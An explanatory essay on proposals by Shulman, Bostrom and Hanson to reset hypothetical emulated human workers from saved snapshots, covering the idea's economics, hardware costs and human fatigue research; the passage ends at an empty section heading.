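# Restoring digital workers from saved snapshots instead of maintaining them

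## What would it mean to restore a digital worker from a snapshot?

Resetting is a proposed way of employing human minds that run as software. An employer would save a snapshot of a rested worker, run a copy until it tired, then erase that copy and start another from the snapshot. The employer would therefore never pay for sleep, holidays or sick leave. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes one version, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson have described others. The practice is still hypothetical because nobody has emulated a human brain.

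Suppose a law firm employs a contract lawyer whose mind runs as software. At eight on Monday morning, when she is well rested and just back from a week's holiday, the firm saves her complete state and starts a copy. The copy reads drafts, argues with the other side and writes up its notes. By six in the evening it is making mistakes, so the firm files the notes and erases the copy. At eight on Tuesday the firm starts a second copy from Monday's saved state. This copy is as fresh as the first one was, but it remembers the holiday as ending last night, and it needs a few minutes with the notes to learn that it is Tuesday and half the contract already exists. If the firm does this every working day, by Christmas it may have had two hundred good days of work, none of which the next copy will remember.

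An emulation is software that reproduces how a particular human brain works, closely enough to think and behave as that person would. An instance is one running copy of an emulation, with its own experiences from the moment it starts. A snapshot is a stored record of an emulation's complete state at one moment. Its owner, which might be an employer or an emulation that controls its own copies, can start any number of instances from it. A reset ends an instance and starts another from an earlier snapshot, so all changes since the snapshot are lost.

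### Why an emulation would get tired, and why copying it is easy

A program could imitate the lawyer without being an emulation of her. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none.

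Running the same internal causes gives the employer the lawyer's skill, and presumably her fatigue as well. Removing only the fatigue would require an understanding of her brain that copying it does not. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares emulation to moving a program onto a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can do that without understanding the program, and engineers who knew how small units of the brain behave could run a whole brain while knowing very little about how it is organised. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) keeps this assumption and allows only a limited set of useful tweaks. Resetting makes most sense when engineers can copy the lawyer but have little idea how to repair her. If somebody could calculate the rested version of a tired brain directly, the employer would use that instead and keep the day's memories too.

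Copying an emulation doesn't require understanding how it works. Its state is a long but finite list of numbers in computer memory that records the condition of each modelled unit and the connections between units. Writing the list to storage makes a snapshot, loading it makes an instance, and a computer can check one list against another digit by digit. Researchers can't read out a living brain this way. To map a brain's wiring down to the synapses, the junctions between neurons, they have to fix dead tissue chemically and image it piece by piece. As Hanson's 1994 essay describes, reading out a mind's state and writing it in elsewhere produces two minds that are identical at the moment of copying and then diverge as their experiences differ.

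A snapshot of a working mind has to include whatever the mind has learned. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain simulator that can run without storing synapses. When a neuron fires, the program recalculates its connections from a seed (a stored starting number), and the same seed always yields the same targets, strengths and delays. This works only if the synapses never change. The lawyer's synapses would change all day, so her snapshot would have to record them.

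### Subjective time and the cost of an hour

An emulation can run faster or slower than a biological brain, so its subjective time, meaning time as it experiences it, can differ from clock time. At a thousand times human speed, a ten-hour working day takes 36 seconds and eight hours of sleep take 29. Sleep would still take 80% as long as the working day, however fast the emulation ran.

Speeding up the lawyer's sleep would not change its cost, because a subjective hour takes a roughly fixed amount of computing. To run her at *s* times human speed, the owner rents *s* times as much hardware for 1/*s* as long. This makes hardware time, the computing needed to run one instance for one subjective hour, a convenient unit of cost. Eight hours of sleep use eight hours of hardware time at any speed. Running them faster gets the lawyer back to her desk sooner, which a client with a deadline may value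 a good deal.

Running cost is only approximately proportional to speed. Hanson thinks the relationship probably holds from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster, but this is an engineering estimate about machines that do not exist. Existing brain simulations support it over a much narrower range. When Feng and colleagues went from 4,608 to 18,432 computing nodes, their whole-brain model ran at 94% of the ideal fourfold speed-up, so each simulated second used about 6% more machine time. With a half-sized brain and eight times the hardware, the figure fell to 71%, or about 40% more machine time per simulated second, because communication between the machines had begun to slow the calculation. On that evidence, an owner who sped up a worker's sleep too much would pay more for each simulated night.

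Brain activity also slightly affects how much computing an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a human-scale simulation whose running speed varied by less than a factor of two across average firing rates from 7 to 30 spikes a second. If an emulation's neurons fired less during sleep, it might need somewhat less computing then than when awake, but still a substantial amount.

### Five things an owner can do with a tired instance

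At six in the evening the lawyer's owner has five options, and they differ in what becomes of her condition and her memories.

| Option | The lawyer afterwards | Hardware time |
|---|---|---|
| Pause: stop the computation and keep its state | As tired as she was at six, with the day's memories, whenever she resumes | None while she is stopped |
| Maintain: keep her running through dinner, sleep and any treatment | Rested, with the day's memories | One hour for each subjective hour |
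| Reset: end this instance and start another from the morning's snapshot | Rested, without the day's memories | None for rest; a little for loading and briefing |
| Retire: let her carry on without work, usually at a slow speed | Free of work, with all her memories | One hour for each subjective hour, but few in a calendar year |
| Delete: end this instance and start nothing in its place | No instance left, though a snapshot may survive | None |

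Pausing an emulated lawyer for the night does not rest her, because recovery is a process her brain has to carry out. An emulation moves forward in steps. At each step, the program applies a fixed rule to the present state and the latest input to get the next state. Fatigue is part of that state. The program takes no steps during a pause, so the state doesn't change, and a lawyer paused at six in the evening and resumed a year later feels as though it is still six in the evening. To rest her, the owner has to run the steps that make up a night's sleep, which uses hardware time. A reset avoids this by replacing her current state with one saved before the fatigue built up, but it also removes everything else she picked up during the day.

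Retirement takes less hardware time than one might expect, because a retired instance can run very slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, it would experience fewer than nine hours in a calendar year, and so use fewer than nine hours of hardware time. The retired lawyer's own thinking would seem normal to her, but the outside world would seem extremely fast.

Resetting and deleting a digital worker both begin with erasing an instance. How much that destroys depends on what remains in storage. In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson says that erasing the last copy of valuable software might be an enormous loss, while erasing one ordinary copy is a very small one. An owner who deletes Monday's instance but keeps the snapshot can restore the lawyer next year without her memories of Monday, but nobody can bring her back if the snapshots are deleted too.

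### Why a few hours of sleep would matter to the market

All the proposals assume a labour market in which these savings matter far more than they would in a human firm. Suppose an emulated lawyer can earn 100 an hour and the hardware to run her rents for 10. Anyone with the right to copy her can make 90 an hour by starting another instance, who is ready to work at once, with no childhood or law school to pay for. Each new copy pushes down the fee for contract work and pushes up the rent for hardware, so copies multiply until the gap closes and making more is no longer profitable. According to Shulman, wages in a perfectly competitive market would end up just sufficient to pay for hardware, bandwidth and the other necessities of running.

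Hanson told Gizmodo in an interview that the wage for a type of job must fall to the sum of three costs: renting and running the hardware, each copy's share of the cost of training one emulation, and whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. The training share shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. If training took twenty subjective years of continuous running, about 175,000 hours of hardware time, and 100,000 copies split the cost, each would have to earn back the cost of less than two hours.

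Once wages have fallen to the cost of hardware, small differences in efficiency decide who stays in business. Suppose one owner gets 10% more work than anyone else out of each hour of hardware time. That owner can offer nearly 10% more for hardware and still make money. Rivals must either match the offer and lose money on every hour, or lose their machines. Shulman argues that even a modest advantage would let one line of emulations outbid the others in this way, until emulations living on their wages could no longer afford the hardware they run on. An owner in such a market would have a strong reason to reduce the hours a worker spends asleep.

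The pressure to be efficient depends on how far wages fall. Hanson expects in *The Age of Em* that almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities once about a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs. A wage three or four times the running cost would allow some inefficiency, at least for a while.

The argument also depends on several assumptions. Some capable people must be willing to have copies of themselves work for very little, though Hanson points out that a few would be enough, since each could fill any number of posts. Those few must not collude. He allows that a family of copies might limit its own numbers to keep its price up, much as software companies charge more than the cost of another download. Governments must fail to restrict copying, which Hanson thinks they could do effectively, but only with difficulty,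 because it would take strong global coordination and a great deal of surveillance. He also assumes that emulations arrive while other kinds of artificial intelligence are less than halfway to human ability. This assumption has held up worst, because AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation since he wrote. If other software already does the contract work cheaply, it limits an emulated lawyer's wage no matter how many copies of her exist.

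### How far brain emulation had come by 2026

Emulating a lawyer's brain is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-neuron resolution. The closest was about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, roughly a millionth of the whole. When that map was first released, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

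Human-scale brain simulations exist. The one by Feng and colleagues has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but its synapses are generated statistically from brain-scan data, so it does not reproduce any particular person's brain. Its synapses are also fixed, so it could not learn a client's name. A slightly earlier human-scale model, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At that rate, a subjective hour would take about three to five days.

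Even the emulation of a fly is unfinished. In September 2026 a new wiring map of a male fruit fly prompted many online videos in which virtual flies played computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demos with available code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strengths and delays. In any case, convincing behaviour is weak evidence that an emulation is faithful. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The combination was biologically meaningless, yet it produced highly realistic fly walking. A future employer who judged an emulation only by its work could likewise mistake an unfaithful emulation for a faithful one.

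According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), experimental data is the main bottleneck, and emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons are possible within the decade. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre, suggests that emulating a human brain will take a few decades.

Progress on wiring maps will not settle whether a finished emulation would feel anything. Hanson conceded in 1994 that some people would doubt that it would, but predicted that many others would believe it because the emulation would act exactly as if it felt. Shulman set the question aside, since an emulation could replace a human worker whether or not it had mental states. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, records the worry that competition might eventually favour artificial minds with no experience. An employer's costs are the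 same on any of these views. Questions about the worker's welfare arise only if the lawyer at six in the evening has experiences, and the arguments about her welfare assume that she does.

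## Who proposed resetting emulated workers, and why?

Three people developed the idea over about twenty years. Hanson's 1994 essay described backups and short-lived copies, but did not mention employers replacing workers because they were tired. Shulman added that step in 2010. Bostrom's 2014 book and Hanson's 2016 book then included resetting in much longer descriptions of an economy of emulations.

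In Hanson's early version, an emulation considers making a copy for a risky venture that would pay very well if it succeeded, but will most likely fail and leave the copy unable to rent its hardware. Some people would refuse because they would see the copy's end as a death. Others would consider it little worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what happened after the copying. Hanson expected competition to favour the second group. The same essay contains something close to a reset, on a timescale of centuries. Hanson thought a mind might go mad, or lose its ability to learn, after several hundred or several thousand subjective years. Owners might then invest in training only backups from before that age.

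### A copy at its best for every short task

Shulman starts from how unevenly people work. Their output drops when they are tired, distracted or bored with a repetitive task, and they produce nothing while asleep. The studies he cites on this are all of humans, and include one on medical errors during extended shifts and one on short rest breaks from computer work. An employer who could have an emulation permanently in her best hour would get much more from her than one who had to take her average. Shulman describes how to do it:

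1. Save the emulation's state regularly.
2. Find the saved state in which she is most productive.
3. When a short task comes in, start an instance from that snapshot.
4. Delete the instance as soon as it finishes, and give its hardware to a fresh copy for the next task.

The second step would be easier with emulations than with people. A law firm can't fairly test a human lawyer on a contract at nine in the morning and again at four, because by four she has already seen it. With an emulated lawyer, the firm could give the contract to copies from forty snapshots, none of whom has seen it, and compare the drafts. The best state might vary with the task, so the firm might keep one snapshot for drafting and another for negotiating.

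Shulman thought the method might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. He gave no calculation for this estimate, which includes gains from better concentration as well as time saved on sleep.

Longer jobs need an extra step, because the worker in the best snapshot knows nothing about the job. She first learns what she needs, then the employer takes a new snapshot and makes copies from it, each of which does a short piece of the job. Suppose the lawyer takes six hours to read a client's file, and the contract then needs forty clauses that take an hour each. Forty copies can each draft one clause with the file fresh in their minds and without the fatigue of drafting the other thirty-nine.

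Shulman doesn't mention that the lawyer would be tired after six hours of reading. The new snapshot would record her tiredness along with the file, so all forty copies would start work tired. The firm would do better to let her have dinner and a night's sleep before saving her. If that takes ten hours, it adds only fifteen minutes per copy. So when a job requires new knowledge, resetting doesn't remove the need for sleep, but it lets many copies share one night of it. If the file led to only two hours of drafting, the firm would probably skip the night's sleep and accept slightly tired copies.

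Shulman mainly asks who would agree to work like this, since the method involves deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations. Workers who cared about their own survival would try to escape. He therefore expects the method to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would each sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An owner with such workers could use the method freely, which could be enough to drive out all competitors in a market with very thin margins.

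### Jobs that need a long memory and jobs that don't

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) discusses resetting as part of a scenario with little regulation, secure property rights and a fairly rapid arrival of cheap digital minds. He says he chose this scenario because it is the easiest to analyse with standard economics, not because it is necessarily the most likely or desirable.

Bostrom notes that a human worker takes between fifteen and thirty years to raise and train, whereas making another copy of an emulation is like loading a program. Businesses could therefore start and end emulated workers as they pleased, and many might live for only one subjective day. If emulations need rest and sleep as people do, he says, it might be cheaper to erase a tired one at the end of the day and load a stored, rested state in its place.

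The drawback of resetting is amnesia, which matters more in some jobs than in others. Bostrom gives the example of an author, who would find it very hard to write a book if she began each day with no memory of what she had already written. He contrasts this with shop assistants and customer service agents, who, once trained, may need to remember anything new for only about twenty minutes, roughly as long as it takes to serve one customer.

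This division depends on how long a worker has to remember what she learns after the snapshot, not on how much training her job takes. A customer service agent might have years of experience with a product, and all of it would be in the snapshot. The contract lawyer falls between Bostrom's two cases. Her negotiation lasts for weeks, but the drafts and her notes preserve most of what has happened. An author has a manuscript, but each morning she would lose her sense of where the next chapter was going and why she had given up on the previous version of it. Bostrom's examples show that resetting would suit some work, but he doesn't estimate how much.

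Resetting every worker would also prevent any of them from improving, so Bostrom expects employers to put some emulations on a separate learning track, even in jobs that don't strictly need a long memory. Some customer service agents might run continuously for many years, with rest and sleep, while coaches and assessors helped them improve. The best would become templates, trained and prepared snapshots from which an employer could start millions of copies a day.

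Bostrom describes how the working day might begin for a copy of such a template. The copy remembers years of training, graduating at the top of his class, a restorative holiday, a good night's sleep, a rousing speech and some stirring music. He is eager to start. He knows he will cease to exist that evening, but this doesn't trouble him much. Emulations who dreaded it would work less well, so employers would not have chosen them as templates. Bostrom is much less sure whether such work would be pleasant.

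### Copies that branch off from a continuing worker

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls his short-lived workers spurs. A spur is a copy that starts at the beginning of a working day and ends or retires by its close. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in an emulation economy, often in tasks that take about one subjective hour. He estimates the saving at a factor of two or three, but spurs lose the chance to learn from their work.

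Unlike with Bostrom's customer service agents, the worker a spur is copied from carries on. Suppose the lawyer makes five spurs and gives each a draft to check. An hour later the spurs are gone and she has five reports. She reads them and carries on with her day, with no memory of checking the drafts. Hanson says emulations would regard a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember.

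This arrangement also keeps the snapshot up to date. Tomorrow's spurs will branch off from the lawyer after she has slept, with today's reports in her memory. Her spurs are never more than a day out of date, whereas a customer service agent who starts from the same template every day grows more outdated until somebody trains a new one. However, somebody has to pay for the lawyer to sleep every night, and her spurs must together earn enough to justify the expense.

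Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams at a time and, in the larger labour markets, to end or retire them together too. He gives few reasons in his outline of the book, but one advantage is that no spur who has lost a day's memories has to work with colleagues who still have theirs. If a team of twelve starts each morning from snapshots taken at the same moment, they have all forgotten the same conversations. Hanson also leaves room for a gentler ending than Shulman or Bostrom does, because a spur can retire instead of being erased. Retirement at a slow speed costs very little, so an employer might be able to offer it to a worker who would otherwise refuse the job.

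### Reasons for a reset other than tiredness

All the proposed reasons except fatigue would give employers grounds for ending instances even if emulations never got tired or rest cost nothing.

**Matching demand.** A call centre might need ten thousand agents at noon and five hundred at midnight. Bostrom expects businesses to start copies as demand rises and end them as it falls, which frees the hardware for other uses. Pausing the surplus agents would free the same hardware, so falling demand alone is no reason to erase them. Erasing makes more sense if agents get tired, because an agent paused at the end of a shift will still be tired when the firm needs her again, and the firm could start a rested copy from the template instead.

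Bostrom also points out that firms whose emulations insisted on staying alive would have to keep paying for workers they no longer needed. He therefore thinks Shulman's superorganisms would have their greatest advantage where the law forbids deleting or indefinitely suspending an emulation without its consent. Where the law did not require consent, employers would have less need of willing workers, though using them would still avoid the trouble of overcoming resistance.

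**Bringing in better versions.** Engineers who can copy a brain without understanding it can't install a new skill in an existing worker. They have to train one emulation and replace the others with copies of it. Shulman imagines trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, building the next template from those who do best, and deleting the rest. He considers this more important than avoiding fatigue, because avoiding fatigue raises output only once, while each round of training can build on the last.

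Small improvements to a template would be worth a lot of effort. If a million copies each work ten hours a day, a 1% improvement is worth 100,000 hours of work daily. Hanson adds that employers would want workers to be as uniform as possible and trainees to vary as much as possible. Variation helps an employer who trains a thousand copies and keeps only the best. If their abilities follow a bell curve, the best trainee will on average be a little over three standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the spread doubles her lead over the average trainee. The employer has no further use for the other 999, so Bostrom's learning track also involves a lot of deletion, even though its trainees get proper rest.

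Hanson and Shulman both propose erasing what emulated workers learn in order to protect secrets. Hanson suggests using spurs, copies that end after a short task, in counselling, auditing and law enforcement. A police spur could read someone's private files, report any crimes it found, and then end, so that nothing else it had read would be kept. Shulman suggests that countries might admit foreign arms inspectors more readily if the inspectors regularly returned to a saved state, since nothing they saw could later help an attacker. In both cases, the protection depends on controlling what the copy can send out before it ends or is reset.

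One reason to reset emulated workers is to prevent their values or loyalties from changing. A snapshot records a worker's motives along with her skills. Shulman suggests that an organisation could test copies of an emulation until it clearly understood her loyalties. The copies would ordinarily diverge as they had different experiences, but if each ran only for a limited time, none would change much. Bostrom likewise expects frequent resets for emulations in sensitive positions.

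Resetting workers to a saved snapshot is attractive because it undoes changes without anyone having to detect them, but it preserves bad values just as it preserves good ones. Shulman says that a government staffed with these workers could use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to make a totalitarian one permanent.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong took the idea to an extreme with an imaginary scientist who has Gandhi's character and Einstein's mind. An emulation of this person works at very high speed on making the world safe, returns to its original state after every subjective hour, and leaves only a written library for the next copy. The hope is that a good person cannot go bad in an hour. Values probably are fairly stable over an hour, at least in a calm person in quiet surroundings, but the library creates two problems. If each copy adds two minutes of essential reading, then after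 thirty copies the next one will spend the whole hour reading. Summaries or longer runs would help for a time, but longer runs also give values more time to shift. The library can also carry changes of mind from one copy to the next, because a reset does not erase it and people's values respond to what they read as well as to what happens to them.

### What brief copies fail to learn

Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, objecting to an arrangement in which a single central emulation allows only brief copies of itself. He thinks this could greatly reduce innovation. Copies who stay in different jobs adapt to them. If one copy of the lawyer spends three years on shipping contracts and another spends them on patent licences, each will know things the other doesn't, and there may be no easy way to merge the two into one mind. The central emulation has to do every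 job from one set of experiences, so even the best available all-rounder may be much worse at shipping contracts than the copy who specialised in them.

Two remarks in Hanson's 1994 essay help show where resetting workers would do the most harm. He writes that people learn most of what they know about most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, and such knowledge is hard to put into notes for a successor. He also writes that a large family of copies might do badly in creative trades because its members think too much alike. In other trades, such as contract law, he suggests that large numbers of standard workers might have an advantage because clients would know exactly what they were getting.

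Shulman's procedure for longer jobs answers part of the objection, because it lets an employer keep more than one snapshot. The firm can give one copy three years of shipping work and another three years of patent work, save both, and start brief copies from whichever it needs. Bostrom similarly suggests that one branch of a talented original could learn accounting and another electrical engineering. He adds that this would produce a variety of skills but not of talents, so an organisation wanting the greatest variety might need more than one original. Hanson accepts much of this in a note at the end of his post. He expects all the workers who do some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and doubts only that this will produce much more coordination on larger scales.

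Taking more snapshots doesn't let the firm merge what different copies have learned. Suppose a hundred copies of the shipping lawyer each spend Tuesday on a different contract. One works out a better insurance clause, and another, after hours on the phone, gets a feel for when a certain shipowner is bluffing. The firm can start Wednesday's copies from one of these two, but then it loses what the other ninety-nine learned. Or it can start everyone from Tuesday morning's snapshot again and hand out notes, which will preserve the clause but probably not the feel for the shipowner.

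The firm also has to know which copy is worth saving. An idea's value often takes weeks to become clear, and the copies in Shulman's proposal are deleted as soon as they finish their task. Saving every copy before deleting it would give the firm time to find out, if storage is cheap enough.

Learning also conflicts with loyalty. Three years of shipping work may change the lawyer's values as well as her knowledge, and a snapshot taken afterwards includes both changes. An employer who relies on resets to keep her values fixed would have to test her again after every new snapshot. Frequent snapshots would keep her knowledge current but give up some of the constancy that Shulman wanted from resets. The employer could preserve more of it by taking fewer snapshots, but the lawyer would then fall increasingly out of date.

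Despite his objection, Hanson does not oppose resetting. In his book, spurs do most of the work, and he accepts that they learn little from it. He expects innovation to matter greatly to emulations, but somewhat less than it does to people now, because more of their economic growth would come from adding hardware and workers. He also expects most wages to go to about a thousand clans, each consisting of all the copies of one original person. That is few by human standards, but far from one central mind. His objection is best read as a limit on how far resetting should go. An employer who followed it would keep at least one worker running and learning in every trade, and would reset the copies who did the routine work.

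The three proposals, in their simplest forms, compare as follows.

| Proposal | How long a copy runs | Main purpose | What happens to the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | One short task, for example under an hour | To have every task done by a worker at her best, and to keep her values from changing | The employer deletes it at once |
| Bostrom | Up to a working day in jobs that need little new memory | To avoid running rest and sleep, match demand, bring in better templates and improve security | The employer erases it and loads a rested state |
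| Hanson | Often about an hour, and at most a working day | To do most work more cheaply, and to keep private information private | It ends or retires, while the worker it came from carries on |

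## How much would an employer save by not running rest and sleep?

A maintained emulation uses hardware day and night. If she works *w* hours out of every 24, each working hour uses 24/*w* hours of hardware time, which is three hours for an eight-hour day and two for a twelve-hour day. A copy who starts from a rested snapshot and works until the firm erases her uses one hour of hardware time per working hour, plus the restart cost (whatever the firm spends on a new copy before she does anything useful).

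Hanson probably bases his estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three on this ratio. He expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day, which makes the ratio two. With ordinary office hours, it would be three. He also expects leisure usually to run faster than work, but that would not change the hardware cost.

Days off raise the ratio further. In 2015, the average working week was 36.1 hours in the European Union and 38.6 in the United States, out of 168 hours in a week (Taris, 2018, *The seventh day*).

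| Schedule of the maintained worker | Working hours a week | Hardware hours per working hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every waking hour, with eight hours' sleep | 112 | 1.5 |
| 12 hours a day, no days off | 84 | 2.0 |
| 12 hours a day, one day off a week | 72 | 2.3 |
| 8 hours a day, no days off | 56 | 3.0 |
| US average | 38.6 | 4.4 |
| EU average | 36.1 | 4.7 |

Sleep accounts for only a factor of 1.5. The rest of the saving comes from eliminating free evenings and weekends. An employer in a fiercely competitive market might have cut those anyway, so the bottom two rows probably overstate what resetting would save in such a market.

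Spurs also save a little less than the table suggests, because the lawyer they branch off from still has to sleep. On a twelve-hour day, she uses 24 hours of hardware for 12 hours of work. Adding five spurs who work an hour each brings the total to 29 hours of hardware for 17 of work, or about 1.7 per working hour. With sixty spurs, the ratio falls to about 1.2. For an employer who starts millions of copies from one template, it is almost one.

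### Why a tired worker is the wrong comparison

Fresh workers may also get more done in an hour. If a fresh copy does *q* times as much per hour as the maintained worker averages over her working day, resetting multiplies the work done per hour of hardware by (24/*w*) × *q*, ignoring the restart cost. Shulman thought short runs from the best snapshot might raise output severalfold. If the maintained worker works eight-hour days, not running her rest and sleep would triple output even if a fresh copy worked no faster. A fivefold gain would require a fresh copy to do 1.7 times as much per hour as that worker, or 2.5 times as much as one on twelve-hour days.

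Shulman cites three studies of human fatigue, but two of them are about people who were badly short of sleep. Those two are little help in estimating *q* if the maintained worker sleeps eight hours a night. The 24/*w* term already includes the cost of that sleep, so her owner can't also count a saving from avoiding the mistakes she would make without it. The useful comparison is between a fresh copy and a well-rested worker during her ordinary week.

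A reset undoes the effects of an hour's concentration, a long day and several weeks of too little sleep all at once. In humans, these effects differ considerably in size, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

### An hour of concentration

The best recent experiment is in Schubert and Wang's *Self-Detrimental Avoidance of Rest* (2025). In it, 790 low-income online workers in South Africa watched for aircraft about to collide. Each ten-minute segment showed 300 pairs of flight paths for two seconds each, and 20 of the pairs were on a collision course. To earn the bonus for a segment, a worker had to catch at least 18 of them. After two segments, a computer randomly gave about half the workers a ten-minute guided rest while the others kept working. Everyone then worked two more segments.

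The rested workers earned 23% more in those last two segments. Pay was all or nothing, so they earned more by passing more often, and the earnings imply a pass rate of about 64%, against about 52% for those who worked straight through. Total earnings from work were about the same for both groups, but only because the last two segments each paid three times as much as the one the rested workers sat out. If every segment had paid the same, the rested group would have earned less, with about 1.3 passes each after the break was assigned, against 1.7 for the others. A reset could in principle restore attention without the ten-minute break. But Schubert and Wang chose this task because attention to it fades quickly, and contract drafting probably suffers less.

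*Frequent short rest breaks from computer work* (Henning, Jacques and colleagues, 1997), one of Shulman's three studies, offers much weaker support. The researchers prompted computer operators at two workplaces to take three 30-second breaks and one three-minute break every hour. Productivity did not improve among the 73 operators at the larger site, but it did among the 19 at the smaller site when the breaks included stretching. The operators took only about half the extra breaks, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to groups.

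Reviews that pool many such studies find that rest breaks have small effects on performance. *The impact of supplementary short rest breaks on task performance* (Wendsche, Lohmann-Haislah and Wegge, 2016) combined 11 samples totalling 705 people. Scheduled breaks improved the quality of work by 0.23 standard deviations and the quantity by 0.12, although they took up 9.3% of working time. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) covered breaks of up to ten minutes. People felt more vigorous and less tired afterwards, but the average gain in performance, across 15 samples and 1,132 people, was 0.16 standard deviations and not statistically significant. If the standard deviation of output between workers is a fifth of the average, a gain of 0.16 standard deviations is about 3% of average output.

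These results could mean that fatigue reduces performance only slightly over an hour or two, or that it reduces performance a lot and a ten-minute break is too short to undo it. Albulescu and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for demanding tasks, since longer breaks helped performance more. A reset returns the worker fully to her rested state, so studies of short breaks could understate how much performance it would restore.

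Wendsche and colleagues describe a "warm-up decrement", a temporary dip in performance after a break while people get back into practice. The best snapshot of the lawyer might therefore be one taken half an hour into her morning rather than when she sits down. Wendsche and colleagues also cite studies in which people performed worse when they expected to work for longer. A copy who knew she had only an hour's work ahead might try harder from the start, so short runs might improve her work for reasons unrelated to tiredness.

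### A long day

In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, a control group who had spent eight hours in bed performed at a largely stable level on tests of alertness and short-term memory for the next 16 hours. Taking brief tests every so often is much easier than negotiating for ten hours, but a lawyer who sleeps properly might still be nearly as quick at six in the evening as at nine in the morning. Resetting her at six would then let the employer avoid running her night's sleep, but would add little to the quality of her afternoon's work.

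The findings on accidents are worse. Taris describes an analysis by Simon Folkard and David Lombardi in which the risk of an accident was fairly low for the first eight hours of a shift, about double after ten and triple after twelve. Taris points out that tripling a very small risk may not matter much in practice. It would matter more in jobs where a single mistake is expensive.

In *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, Barger, Ayas and colleagues (2006) collected 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 first-year doctors in the United States. The doctors reported at least one serious error due to fatigue in 3.8% of months with no shifts of 24 hours or more, and in 16% of months with five or more such shifts. For the same doctor, the odds of reporting such an error were 7.5 times as high in months with five or more long shifts as in months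 with none.

That figure is weak evidence about an emulated lawyer. The long shifts lasted 32 hours on average, and no sensible owner would run a worker that long, with or without resets. The doctors also judged for themselves which errors fatigue had caused, and somebody who has just been awake all night could easily blame fatigue. The odds of reporting errors with other causes were only 1.4 times as high in the months with the most long shifts. In those months the doctors also worked 79 hours a week instead of 56, so the extra hours might account for most of that increase.

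Barger and colleagues also describe a randomised trial with a more modest result, in which doctors on the traditional schedule made 36% more serious errors than doctors whose shifts lasted less than 16 hours. According to the commentary *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?*, when other studies looked at shortening doctors' hours, complications and errors rose in some, fell in others, and did not change in the rest. One possible reason is that shorter shifts mean more handovers, and doctors can forget to pass something on at each one. Resetting a digital worker also requires a handover, because the restored worker has no memory of anything since the snapshot. An employer who resets very often might therefore have fewer errors from fatigue but more from incomplete briefings.

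### Weeks of short nights

The evidence is strongest for lost sleep that builds up. In the experiment Shulman cites, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) assigned 48 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks, or to three nights without sleep. The people on four or six hours got steadily worse, and by the end their thinking was as impaired as if they had missed up to two whole nights of sleep. Lapses of attention rose almost in line with the total time people spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day, which fits the finding that an ordinary waking day does little harm by itself. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) describes a similar experiment with 66 volunteers, in which lapses rose steadily over a week among people allowed three hours in bed a night.

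People are poor judges of this decline. Van Dongen's volunteers felt sleepier at first, but their sleepiness ratings then rose only slightly while their performance kept falling. Schubert and Wang saw something similar over a single hour, when only 19% of their workers asked for the break that would have raised their pay. An employer deciding when to reset an emulation should therefore measure her work rather than ask how she feels.

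Sleep debt would also be expensive to repair by maintenance. In *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*, volunteers spent four hours in bed on each of five nights, then had a single recovery night of zero to ten hours. The longer they slept, the better they could stay awake and the more mental work they got through, but their vigilance and mood did not recover in the same way. A reset clears the whole debt at once, provided the snapshot has none.

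A snapshot's sleep debt could be hard to detect. After ten hours in bed, people with a long-standing sleep debt perform normally for the first several hours and then deteriorate much faster than others, especially at night. A firm that tested a snapshot for an hour each morning would miss this. Although the debt would do no harm to copies who ran for only an hour, it could impair copies who ran for ten hours in the later part of their run.

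Long weeks may also reduce how much a worker produces per hour. Taris reports the economist John Pencavel's study of British munitions workers in the First World War, most of them women on piece rates. Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 a week and more slowly after that, and a 70-hour week produced little more than a 56-hour one. If that held for emulations, a maintained worker could never produce much more than 56 hours' worth of output a week. Each useful hour would then take about three hours of hardware time, even if she worked longer, and the saving on Hanson's twelve-hour schedule would be closer to a factor of three than two. Filling shells in 1916 is a weak guide to office work, though, and Hanson expects emulations to come from people with unusual stamina.

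### How much freshness adds

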